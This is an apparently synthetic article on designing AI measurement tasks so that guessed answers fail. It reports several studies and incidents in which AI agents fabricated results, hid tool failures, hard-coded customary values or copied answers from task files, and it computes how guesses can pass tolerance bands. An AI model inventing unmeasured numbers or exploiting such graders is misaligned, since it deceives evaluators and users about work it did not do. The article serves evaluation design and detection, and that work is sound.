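# Keeping true values away from likely guesses in measurement tasks for AI models

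## Why a measured value must differ from a plausible guess

A measurement task requires an AI model to find an answer by examining or running something supplied with the task. The model may have to count the rows of a file that meet a condition, average a column of sensor readings, or time a program. Evaluators use these tasks to learn whether a model does the work it reports having done. A program usually grades the answer by comparing it with the correct number, so a model that skips the work and guesses can still pass if its guess is close enough.

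Suppose a model is given a small trained classifier that sorts product reviews into positive and negative, a file of 2,000 labelled reviews, and a Python environment in which to run the classifier. It must report the classifier's accuracy, meaning the share of reviews on which the output matches the label. The test designer generated the reviews with a script that starts from a seed, a number that initialises its random generator. Rerunning the script with the same seed reproduces the same 2,000 reviews, and changing the seed produces new ones. The designer runs the classifier on the file and counts 1,760 matches, so the true value, the number the grader treats as correct, is 0.88. Honest solvers may round differently or handle a malformed row differently, so the grader accepts any answer within 0.02 of the true value, a tolerance band from 0.86 to 0.90.

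Now let the model never run the classifier. Perhaps the file failed to load, or perhaps the model took a shortcut. Going by what small review classifiers generally achieve, it answers 0.87. A number that a model gives from general expectation, without taking the measurement, is a prior guess, and here the guess passes. Had the designer produced a file on which the classifier gets only 1,260 reviews right, the true value would be 0.63, the band would run from 0.61 to 0.65, and the same 0.87 would miss it by a wide margin. A model that did run the classifier passes either way. Only the file with the true value of 0.63 tells the two models apart. (Real guesses scatter, so a guess passes with some probability and not for certain; a later section calculates that probability for this example.)

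### Remembered answers and typical answers

Test designers already try to prevent models from answering from memory. A model trained on much of the web may have seen a public test set along with its published results, and can then give the right number without measuring anything. Newly generated data prevents this, because nobody has published, for example, a classifier's accuracy on reviews that a script generated yesterday.

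The 0.87 in the example did not come from memory of the file, though, and fresh data does nothing against it. Keep the classifier and the script as they are, let the classifier be right 88% of the time in the long run, and change only the seed. Each seed gives a new file, and the accuracy varies from file to file with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{2000}} \approx 0.007$$

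About 95% of seeds therefore produce a true value between 0.866 and 0.894. Even if the designer generated a thousand new files, an answer of 0.87 would pass on most of them. A model could give that answer based on the typical value for such files, without any information about the particular file.

If a well-known classifier scores an unusual 0.63 on a well-known public dataset, a model that guesses a typical value fails, but one that remembers the published figure still passes. To rule out both guessing and remembering, a designer has to generate new data and make sure that its true value is not the usual one.

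*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent driven by the model GLM-5.2 relied on the customary value of a constant. The task was to learn the dynamics of Lorenz-96, a set of equations used as a toy model of the atmosphere, from noisy and sparse observations. One constant in these equations, the forcing F, is customarily set to 8. The agent wrote a program that fixed F at 8 and ran the textbook equations forward. The program also estimated F from the data, at 8.004, but then used 8 whenever the estimate lay within five standard errors of 8. The forecast error was 0.0, against 0.21 for the published method used as the baseline, and the judge ruled the run invalid. Knowing the customary value was enough, without recalling these particular observations, because whoever generated the data had used that value too. If the data had been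 generated with a different F, a solver that simply assumed 8 would have forecast badly.

### Do models report numbers they have not measured?

This matters because models do not always run what they are given. The clearest early evidence comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a set of 201 open-ended research tasks drawn from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences. To test the stage at which an agent writes code and runs experiments, the researchers gave ten hand-picked tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An automated judge, made of two language models working from a written rubric, reviewed the agent's code, execution logs and results. It found that in eight of the ten tasks, the reported results rested on synthesized or placeholder data instead of an actual run. This is the source of the widely repeated figure that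 coding agents produce fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of cases.

In the execution logs, fabrication tends to start when the agent hits a runtime error or a missing software dependency. Instead of stopping or reporting the failure, it generates results to fill the gap. Chen and colleagues found that it did this even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports the same trigger in a much smaller task, where a model that could not debug its Python code used hypothetical values to answer a question about a data file.

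The human reviewers in *MLR-Bench* mostly read the finished papers, and they caught some of the fabrications by noticing numbers that could not be right. One reviewer objected that a paper reported 0.65 for random sampling, which ought to score close to 0.5. The automated judge, which could open the code and the logs, found more cases. A reader who has only the number can catch an invented value if it is implausible, but will miss one that looks normal. A program that grades a measurement task by its final number also has only that number to judge. It can compare the number with the true value, but this helps only if the true value differs from what the model would invent.

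The 80% figure is imprecise because it represents eight cases in ten, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The sample also covers only one agent, with a model from early 2025. The figure counts tasks whose results rested on made-up data, which is a broader category than a model guessing one accuracy figure. A second check in the same work is somewhat more reliable because human annotators verified what the judges had flagged. It covered papers by two research agents on the same ten tasks. Faked experimental results appeared in more than half of the tasks for each agent, and in nearly every paper by one of them, AI Scientist V2.

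Newer models invent results less often, though rates vary widely between models. Fei and colleagues ran eight agents on 100 research tasks each and had an AI judge inspect everything the agents left behind. They had checked the judge against human labels on 50 runs. It found fabricated metrics, tables or charts in 3 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, 3 of Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 of Qwen3.7-Max. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each to existing scientific work. Of the 135 papers, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed the agent had completed work that it had not. Six of the nine agents reported contradictory numbers in 11 to 14 of their 15 papers, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

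However, a number that contradicts the records is not necessarily invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled individual numerical claims in 18 of these papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of these, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as another experiment, or a single run where the paper reported an average. The other 6 had no source, but even those were not clearly fabrications, since an agent may compute a value and never save it. Invented numbers are therefore probably the smaller part of the problem in papers of this kind.

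Designers still need to address the problem when models rarely invent answers, because the test exists to find those rare cases. If a model invents its answer on 3 items in 100 and all three answers fall inside their bands, it gets the same score as a model that measured every time. An agent may also admit that its tool failed and offer a best guess. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) grades this separately from a confident answer that hides the failure, but a grader that reads only the number cannot distinguish the two.

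### An unmeasured number that was roughly right

A made-up number passes a grader that holds the true value only if it is close to that value. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a made-up number was close. The paper catalogues 28 incidents from four AI agent systems that the team built for climate and Earth-science data. One of these systems, ClimSight, answers questions about the climate at a given place. Asked about an inland city, it stated that the city lay "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The data it had received did not include this distance. The language model had supplied it from general knowledge, the value was roughly right, and nothing in the answer distinguished it from the numbers that did come from data.

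The answer of 392 kilometres is more misleading because it looks calculated, whereas people who guess a distance tend to say 400. If an evaluator had used this distance as a measurement task with a tolerance of about ten per cent, the answer might well have passed, and the evaluator would have concluded that the system could read coastline data.

In another entry in the catalogue, the extraction of climate data failed and left the table of variables empty, yet the system gave a fluent final answer without warning the user; the developers discovered the failure by reading the log. In a further entry, agents that could not download a file filled the variables with random numbers. Comparison with the true values would usually expose such numbers, unless the agent had centred them on the values it expected. An answer drawn from a model's general knowledge is harder to catch, and the more accurate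 that knowledge is, the closer the answer will be to the true value. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that the catalogue illustrates kinds of failure and cannot be used to estimate how common they are. It does establish that a number that does not come from a measurement can be close enough to the truth to look like one that does.

### What the designer controls

The designer of a measurement task can set the true value, the width of the tolerance band, and how much a model can infer from the task description, but cannot decide whether the model will measure.

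A true value works well when it is far from the likely guesses, whether it is higher or lower. In the review example, 0.63 is a good choice because models would guess something in the high 0.80s. If the task were to report the share of heads in a file of simulated coin tosses, the obvious guess would be 0.5, and a true value of 0.88 would work very well.

Moving the true value away from the guess doesn't help if the band of accepted answers still includes the guess. A band of 0.25 on either side of 0.63 extends to 0.88, so it accepts 0.87. The band can also be too narrow. With a true value of 0.88, the designer could reject 0.87 by accepting only answers within 0.004. But rounding to two decimals can shift a correct answer by up to 0.005, so the same rule would fail some models that had run the classifier correctly when the exact accuracy fell roughly halfway between two round figures.

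The task description is the easiest of these to overlook, since a designer who has worked to produce an unusual value may then reveal it there. In another run from Fei and colleagues, the task was to learn from example data how to solve certain differential equations. For one equation, the README stated the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without ever reading the training data and got an error of almost zero. A hint can do as much damage as a stated answer. Suppose the designer of the review task lowers the accuracy to 0.63 by reversing a third of the labels, and the instructions mention this. A model that expects 0.87 on clean labels can then calculate 0.87 × 2/3 + 0.13 × 1/3 ≈ 0.62, which is inside the band, without opening the file.

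## What models answer when they have not measured

To keep a true value away from the likely guesses, a designer has to know what models guess. One answer from one model is not enough, because the same model may give a different number on the next run, and a new wording or a different model may move the answer further. The designer needs the guess distribution, which is the spread of prior guesses over repeated samples, wordings and models.

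### How to collect the guesses

The designer takes the exact prompt the tested model will receive, removes the data and tools, and requires a number. In the review example, the prompt would still describe the classifier, the 2,000 reviews and the answer format, but it would come without the file or the Python environment, and an added line would ask for a best estimate. The designer sends this prompt many times, each in a fresh conversation, repeats the process with several rewordings and with each model that will take the test, and keeps every answer.

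The data has to be absent, because models are bad at following instructions to answer as if they had not seen it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions that had already been settled. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before a given date did not make them forecast as they do when they don't know the outcome.

Each guess also needs its own call. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for a single estimate and, separately, for five estimates in one reply. One question was how likely it is that a certain keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. A GPT-6.1 model answered 2% when asked for one number, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five. The five numbers are spread around the single answer, but they don't show how often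 the model would give each of them if asked afresh. The wording of the request can also change the answers. In a further experiment, asking for a weight with each estimate raised three measures of error by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

Asking a model to describe the distribution of its answers cannot replace sampling them either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports trials in which a model had to choose among options with prescribed probabilities, such as 50%, 30% and 20%. In each of these trials, the model put at least 97.6% of its probability on a single option.

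The sampling settings should match those of the evaluation. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, one call is not enough, because it doesn't show the second most probable answer. When two answers are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model gives. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, ran open-weight models on two machines that store numbers in different formats, and the top answer changed in 8 of 125 cases.

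An answer that a model gives 3% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 calls, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Repeating one wording cannot reveal what another would produce, so ten wordings with 20 calls each are usually more informative than one wording with 200. Some replies will contain no usable number, and the designer should count these separately because declining to guess is different from guessing badly.

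The full list of answers matters because an average can mislead. Suppose half the answers to a task are 0.50 and half are 0.90. The mean is 0.70, which no model gave. A designer who looked only at the mean would avoid 0.70 and might choose 0.90 as the true value, making half the guesses correct. Counting each exact value before any rounding or grouping shows which guesses are common.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a more elaborate method in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They chained GPT-4's inferences, feeding each one into the next, until the answers reflected the model's prior expectations more than the starting point. The results broadly resembled human expectations about everyday quantities. The direct question is probably better for designing a test, because it is closer to what happens when a model has to fill in a number it failed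 to measure.

### The usual count in altered pictures

For some questions, nearly all guesses are the same number. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, changed the well-known counts of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg, mammals a fifth and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and altered flags, chess positions and game boards. They also used optical illusions and patterned grids with one odd cell. Five vision-language models then answered neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

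All five models were right every time on the unaltered pictures. Their mean accuracy on the seven kinds of test image was 17.05%, with 2.12% for animals and 6.13% for logos. Of all answers, 75.70% matched a wrong answer that the researchers had written down beforehand. This was the usual count for most kinds of image, the textbook answer for the illusions, and the number that the surrounding cells suggest for the grids. Each counting question came in two wordings, and mean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across five repetitions of the experiment, so chance does not explain the result.

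These models had the pictures and could have counted, so their answers are not strictly prior guesses. But their wrong answers show that they fall back on the number anyone would have predicted. A later section discusses why a model overrides data it has seen.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested the same idea on 16 models, most of them newer, and added a human comparison. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each showing the same subject in the same scene, once with the usual number of some part and once with an altered number, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority answer of 25 annotators who saw each picture for a few seconds. The altered pictures were therefore only slightly harder to read, at least for people answering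 as a group.

On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors were the usual count. The questions were multiple choice, which could have inflated that share by listing the usual count as an option. When the models had to write the number themselves, 53.2% of their answers were wrong and 39.3% were the usual count, so the usual count still made up about 74% of errors. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning for these tests. Switching it on for four of the models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

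Ordinary pictures cannot show whether a model counted. A model will answer that an ordinary rabbit has two ears whether it counts them or recognises a rabbit and recalls the usual number. On the altered pictures, 49.5% of answers were correct, 39.1% were the usual count and 11.4% were some other number. If the models had behaved the same way on the ordinary pictures, the first two groups would both have been right, for a total of 88.6%, close to the observed 91.6%. Models that fall back on the usual count in nearly four cases out of ten would therefore probably still score about 90% on ordinary pictures.

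Testing only on ordinary pictures also gives a misleading ranking of how well models count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, well behind the open-weight Gemma-4-31B with 64.6%.

How often models give the usual number also varies from item to item. The models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered pictures of bugs and 9% of those of housing, so a designer should collect guesses for each item rather than once for the whole test. Models can also answer with nothing to look at. A later section describes models that answered measurement questions about videos consisting only of black frames.

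### Quantities with no usual value

Most measurement tasks concern quantities that vary from case to case. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models estimate averages that probably nobody has published. The averages came from three large datasets, on jobs, company finance and health, filtered by randomly chosen conditions. One was the mean weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury lies within a certain range. For each of 178 such quantities, the models had to give a probability distribution for the true value without seeing the data.

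The researchers compared these distributions with estimates from small samples of records. Overall, estimates from a model's general knowledge were about as good as estimates from five records. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-record estimate in 74.3% of cases for the health data, 50.8% for finance and 37.0% for jobs. Against 30 records, its rates for health and jobs dropped to 37.8% and 8.7%.

If the values in a column have standard deviation σ, the average of five records typically misses the column's true average by σ/√5, or about 0.45σ. A solver who averages the whole column has no such error. For quantities of this kind, the designer can easily set a tolerance band that accepts measured answers and rejects most guesses, even without moving the true value.

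All the model families tended to guess too high, so a designer cannot assume that guesses centre on the natural value. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, which is another reason to sample actual answers.

Models do even worse at predicting the results of new experiments. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, without web search, to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 26% across models, while experts in the relevant fields reached about 20%. For questions with a numerical answer, other experts had set a tolerance band of acceptable values in advance.

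The 14% to 26% accuracy combines three question formats, so it is not the chance that a guessed number passes. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. If each has one correct option, random picks would contribute 10 to 13 percentage points to the total. The models generally did worst on the numerical questions. But the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may predict better. Accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of the models' confidence, so a designer can't find the guessable items by asking models how confident they are in each answer.

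Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how well models guess scores like the accuracy in the review example. They collected 2,290 published benchmark scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and described the task and test set-up behind each one, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. GPT-5 then predicted each score from the description alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 for results from 2025, after its training data ended. Always answering the average of all the scores would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Because GPT-5 did about as well on the later results, it was probably inferring the scores and not just remembering them.

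Whether a band of 2 points either way keeps out guesses depends on how predictable the values are within the particular test. The average error of almost 15 points gives a designer little reassurance, because this collection mixes very easy and very hard benchmarks. The accuracies on review files from a single script lie much closer together, as the previous section showed.

### Round numbers and favourite numbers

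When models guess, they give some plausible numbers far more often than others. *CBEval* (2024) reports that when a model graded 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100, the grades clustered on multiples of 5. The most common score across several datasets and measures was 65. The models could read the essays, so they were not guessing blindly, but a similar habit in answers given without measuring would produce spikes at values such as 0.85 and 0.90.

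When asked to pick a random number, models given further training to follow requests (instruction tuning) do the reverse and avoid multiples of 10. Ansari calculated the exact probability of every answer for 18 families of open-weight models, using ranges from 1–5 up to 1–100. Leaving aside the two ends of the range, the tuned models gave multiples of 10 between 0% and 12% of the probability they would have in a uniform choice. The same models before tuning treated multiples of 10 about like other numbers. The tuned models also almost never chose the lowest or highest number.

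Some models strongly favour particular numbers. For a number between 1 and 10, the most probable answer was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. For a number between 1 and 100, it was most often 42. One tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, asked for a number from 1 to 30, gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 100%. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured 47, 57, 42 and 73 between 1 and 100, and that a clear preference remained even at very high temperatures.

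Inventing a measurement differs from picking a random number, so these experiments do not establish which habit a model follows when it fabricates a measurement. It may depend on whether the model is giving an honest estimate or a value meant to look measured. ClimSight's 392 kilometres, in the previous section, looked like the second kind. A designer should look for spikes at round values, at unround values such as 0.87, and at any conventional value in the field, such as the forcing of 8 in the Lorenz-96 equations.

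A designer also can't get rid of a spike by forbidding the value. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the researchers told a model not to use the number it gave most often. The model never gave that number, but its answers concentrated on a different one. If a task's instructions warn that the usual value is wrong, the designer has to collect the guesses again with the warning included.

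### Why the exact task text matters

When a model guesses a value, it draws on everything in the prompt, including names. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, had GPT-5.5 predict a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of five similar models. The median error was 3.50 points when the prompt gave the real names of models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when neutral labels replaced the names and the numbers stayed the same. Part of the improvement with real names may come from leaderboards that GPT-5.5 remembered.

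Small details of a task also change guesses. Park and colleagues took 50 descriptions of multiple-choice or classification tasks and changed only the number of possible answers, from 2 to 20. GPT-5 is the main predictor in their work. In all 50 tasks, predicted accuracy tended to fall as the number of options increased, by 15.6 points on average. In the review example, a prompt that mentions five star ratings would probably lead to lower guesses than one that mentions only positive and negative.

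Units can matter even more. Renda and colleagues left one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of their main analysis because it misread the units and produced errors orders of magnitude larger than the other models did. If a task does not make clear whether the answer should be a fraction or a percentage, guesses will split into one group near 0.87 and another near 87.

Even the first words of the reply can change which answer is most probable. When Ansari asked the tuned Qwen3-1.7B model for a random number between 1 and 30, its most probable answer was 12, with a probability of 81%. When the reply to the same request had to begin with the word "Answer", the most probable number was 15, at 99%.

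A designer should therefore collect guesses using the real task text, with its file names, column headings, units and answer format, rather than a shortened question such as what accuracy small review classifiers usually reach. The prompt should also include any sample answer from the format instructions, since a model may copy it. Rewordings can show how much the guesses change, but the original wording must be among the versions tested.

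### Other models and later releases

A guess distribution measured on some models may not hold for others. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, compared three closely related Qwen models on choosing a number from 1 to 30. Two gave 17 about 80% of the probability, while the third split almost evenly, 53% on 15 and 47% on 17. In Ansari's data on tuned models, no single number was the favourite in more than 42% of cases for ranges above 1–10.

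A new release can therefore shift the spikes, and the previous version is a weak guide to where they will go. Ansari compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning. The answers of all 15 became less uniform, but the probability of 17 rose in ten models and fell in five. Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 before tuning and almost never gave it afterwards. Such shifts happen easily with random numbers, because no fact makes 17 a better answer than another number. Guesses about a classifier's accuracy draw on some real knowledge and may be steadier, though a newer model that knows more would also guess closer to the natural value. A designer who keeps a test in use should collect guesses again for each new model and keep different models' answers separate, because pooling them can hide one model's strong favourite.

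Guesses that the designer openly requests may also differ from numbers that a model makes up during a real task. The designer asks for a guess without providing any data, but a model in the middle of a task may have read the first rows of the file, seen an error message, or obtained a partial result before the program crashed. None of the experiments above tests whether the two kinds of guesses come from the same distribution. One remedy is to collect a second set of guesses by simulating a realistic failure, in which the model gets the full task with a tool that returns an error, and recording whatever number it reports. Where the two sets differ, the designer should avoid the likely values in both.

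## The probability that a guess falls inside the tolerance band

Once a designer has collected a list of guesses, the lucky-guess probability of an item is the share of those guesses that the grader would accept. For a true value *t* and a tolerance of *d* on either side, it is

$$p(t) = P(t-d \le G \le t+d)$$

where *G* is a guess drawn at random from the guess distribution. If 61 of 200 guesses in the review task lie between 0.86 and 0.90, the estimate for a true value of 0.88 is 61/200, or 30.5%.

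A formula for the guess distribution makes it easier to see how this number changes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that guesses follow a normal distribution with mean 0.87 and standard deviation 0.05. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The band from 0.86 to 0.90 starts 0.2 standard deviations below the mean guess and ends 0.6 above it, so

$$p(0.88) = \Phi(0.6) - \Phi(-0.2) \approx 0.726 - 0.421 = 0.305$$

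With a tolerance of 0.05, the band runs from 0.83 to 0.93, and the probability rises to Φ(1.2) − Φ(−0.8) ≈ 67%. If the true value is 0.63 and the tolerance is 0.02, the band lies more than four standard deviations below the mean guess, and the probability is Φ(−4.4) − Φ(−5.2), about five in a million. If the tolerance around 0.63 is 0.25, as in the earlier example of an overly wide band, the probability is 58%.

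The figure of five in a million assumes that guesses follow the normal curve even far from its centre, which real guesses probably don't do. If one guess in a hundred were drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, those guesses alone would add 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.04% to the overall pass rate, about 75 times the original figure. Sampling can't confirm such small probabilities either. When none of 200 guesses falls in the band, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a lucky guess is still about 1.5%.

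Rounding also changes the probability. If models round the same normally distributed guesses to two decimals, a band that includes both edges accepts 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, and the probability rises from 30.5% to 37.6%. A band that excludes its edges accepts only the middle three values, for a probability of 23.1%. Floating-point error can determine whether an edge value is accepted. In Python, 0.90 − 0.88 comes out slightly larger than 0.02, so a simple comparison rejects 0.90. Running the real grading code on real guesses and counting how many pass avoids the problem.

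The answer format alone therefore offers little protection against guessing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric for spotting tests that a model can pass by guessing, and treats a pass rate of 10% or more from guessing as a moderate problem. It lists floating-point answers as an example of a format that makes guessing correctly extremely unlikely or impossible. The review task has a floating-point answer, but when the true value is 0.88, its lucky-guess probability is three times the rubric's threshold.

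### A guesser who knows how the true values arise

The naive guesser considered so far relies only on general expectations about review classifiers. An informed guesser also knows how the designer's script draws the true values, but not which value it drew for a given item. A model could learn the script's method from published code or from training on earlier versions of the test, or infer it from what test designers tend to do.

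Let *T* be the true value of a randomly drawn item. A fixed guess *g* passes whenever *T* lies within *d* of it, so the best success rate is

$$p^* = \max_g P(g-d \le T \le g+d)$$

Let *p*\* be the largest probability that any one interval of width 2*d* captures. Always guessing the midpoint of that interval succeeds with probability *p*\*, and no strategy without information about the particular item does better. Varying the guess at random gives an average of the individual guesses' success rates, which can't exceed the largest of them. So *p*\* is an upper limit on the average lucky-guess probability of every model that answers blind, whatever its guess distribution.

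The informed and naive guessers can pass the review test at very different rates. If the designer changes only the seed, true values cluster around 0.88 with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The informed guesser answers 0.88 every time and passes on 99.4% of files, while the naive guesser passes on about 30%. If the designer lowers the classifier's long-run accuracy to 0.63 for every file, naive guesses almost never pass, but the informed guesser switches to 0.63 and again passes on nearly all files.

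In the third version, the designer reverses a different share of the labels in each file, so that the true values spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.75. A band of width 0.04 then contains at most 0.04/0.35 = 11.4% of them, and the naive guesser passes about 0.1% of the time. Spreading the values out is necessary to limit the informed guesser, because moving them away from the usual guess defeats only the naive one.

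### The same quantity in probability theory and cryptography

Probability theorists call this quantity the concentration function. Kühn and Schilling (2022), in *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications*, define it for a random variable *X* and an interval length ℓ as

$$Q_X(\ell) = \sup_x P(x \le X \le x+\ell)$$

where "sup" is the maximum, or the limit that the probabilities approach if there is no maximum. A tolerance of *d* on either side corresponds to ℓ = 2*d*, so *p*\* = *Q*_T(2*d*). The mathematician Paul Lévy introduced the function to study sums of random variables, and the entry *Concentration function* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists Lévy's book of 1937 on that subject.

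For values spread evenly from *a* to *b*, the function equals ℓ/(*b* − *a*), up to a maximum of 1. For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, it equals 2Φ(ℓ/(2σ)) − 1. These formulas give the 11.4% and 99.4% above.

One useful property that Kühn and Schilling list is that *Q*(ℓ + ℓ′) is at most *Q*(ℓ) + *Q*(ℓ′), so doubling the width of the band can at most double the best guesser's success. This property also means that *p*\* has a minimum for a given range and band. Nine bands of width 0.04 cover the range from 0.40 to 0.75, so at least one of them must hold a ninth or more of the true values. *p*\* therefore cannot fall below 11.1%, however the values are drawn from that range, and the even spread is already close to this minimum at 11.4%. To get below 11.1%, the designer needs a wider range or a narrower band.

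The other property is that if *X* and *Y* are independent, the concentration function of their sum is no larger than that of either one alone. Adding an independent random shift to the true values therefore never makes the best guess more likely to fall inside the tolerance band.

Cryptographers met the same problem with keys derived from noisy readings, such as iris scans. Two scans of the same eye are never identical, so a procedure called a fuzzy extractor produces the same key from any reading close enough to the original. An attacker then doesn't need the exact reading, only one within the permitted distance, just as a guesser needs only a number inside the tolerance band. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith (2020), in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, measure the difficulty of this attack by the fuzzy min-entropy of the distribution *W* of readings:

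$$H^{\mathrm{fuzz}}_{d,\infty}(W) = -\log_2 \max_{w'} P(W \text{ lies within distance } d \text{ of } w')$$

For a single number, this is −log₂ *p*\*. It measures guessing difficulty in bits, and each extra bit halves the best guess's chance of success. The evenly spread review test has about 3.1 bits, and the version that changes only the seed has less than 0.01.

Ordinary min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the single most likely value, would overstate how hard the value is to guess because it ignores the tolerance band. When only the seed changes, the most likely number of correctly classified reviews out of 2,000 has a probability of about 2.7%, which gives 5.2 bits. But the grader accepts any count within 40 of the true one, so it would nearly always accept a guess of 1,760.

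Fuller and colleagues also warn that an attacker may know the distribution better than the person who built the system, and may have more time to study it once the system is in use. The same applies to a published test. If a test relies on models not knowing how its true values arise, the next training run could remove that protection, whereas a low *p*\* limits successful guessing even if models know the full distribution. However, nothing shows that current models guess as well as an informed guesser could, so *p*\* is a worst case, and the collected guesses give a better estimate of how often models guess within the tolerance band today.

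### Absolute and relative tolerance

An absolute tolerance accepts answers within a fixed distance of the true value, such as 0.02, while a relative tolerance accepts answers within a fixed percentage of it. Chart-reading tests mostly use relative tolerances. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists nine earlier works that all accept errors of up to 5%. The choice affects guessing because a relative band is wider for larger true values.

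Take a counting task with true values between 10 and 10,000 and a tolerance of 5% of the true value. A guess *g* passes when 0.95*t* ≤ *g* ≤ 1.05*t*, which means that the true value must lie in the interval

$$\frac{g}{1.05} \le t \le \frac{g}{0.95}$$

The width of this interval is about 0.1*g*, so it grows in proportion to the guess.

If the generator draws true values uniformly, every stretch of the same width holds the same share of them, and the best guess is the one with the widest interval. Raising *g* helps until the upper end of the interval reaches 10,000, which happens at *g* = 9,500. That guess passes for all true values from about 9,048 to 10,000:

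$$\frac{10{,}000 - 9{,}500/1.05}{10{,}000 - 10} \approx \frac{952}{9{,}990} \approx 9.5\%$$

A guess of 100 passes for true values from about 95 to 105, which make up only 0.1% of the total. Large guesses are more likely to pass because uniform draws put 90% of the true values above 1,000, where the tolerance bands are also widest. A model that always answers 9,500 passes almost one item in ten, even though the test seems to cover three orders of magnitude.

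Log-uniform draws remove this advantage. Here the generator draws the logarithm of the true value uniformly, so a third of the items fall between 10 and 100, a third between 100 and 1,000, and a third between 1,000 and 10,000. The probability that the true value lies between two numbers now depends only on their ratio. For any guess from 10.5 to 9,500, the ends of the interval have the ratio 1.05/0.95, and the guess passes with probability

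$$\frac{\ln(1.05/0.95)}{\ln(10{,}000/10)} \approx \frac{0.1001}{6.908} \approx 1.4\%$$

The way of drawing values has to match the kind of tolerance, however, and log-uniform draws are a poor choice when the tolerance is absolute. With a tolerance of ±5, a guess of 15 passes for all true values from 10 to 20, which make up ln 2/ln 1,000 ≈ 10% of log-uniform draws. With uniform draws, the best guess passes only 0.1% of the time.

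| Tolerance | Best constant guess, uniform draws | Best constant guess, log-uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 either way | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 5% of the true value | 9.5% | 1.4% |

Graders also differ in which value they use to calculate the percentage error. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) divides the error by the true value, as in the calculation above. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of how well software extracts the contents of documents, allows an error of up to 1% of the true value or the answer, whichever is larger. With a 5% tolerance, that rule would accept a guess *g* for true values from 0.95*g* to *g*/0.95. The best constant guess would then succeed slightly more often, 9.8% of the time for uniform draws and 1.5% for log-uniform ones.

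A relative tolerance is easiest to pass by guessing when a quantity's values are far from zero compared with how much they vary. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 and 2008 count as the same answer under a 5% rule. A model that always answers 2000 would pass for every year from 1905 to 2105. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% margin for other numbers but requires years to match exactly. Temperatures have a similar problem, since a 5% tolerance is one degree at 20 °C but almost 15 degrees when the same temperature is given as 293 kelvin.

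A relative band shrinks to almost nothing as the true value approaches zero, so some graders add a minimum width. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a grader that accepts an error up to a percentage of the true value or a fixed floor, whichever is larger, and uses the floor only for quantities that can lie near zero. With such a rule, an answer of 0 passes whenever the true value is no larger than the floor. If a task asks how much a classifier's accuracy changed between two files, and most changes are smaller than the floor, a model can pass most items by reporting no change.

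### Several attempts

Some tests let a model try an item more than once and count it as passed if any attempt is right. If each attempt is a fresh, independent draw with lucky-guess probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

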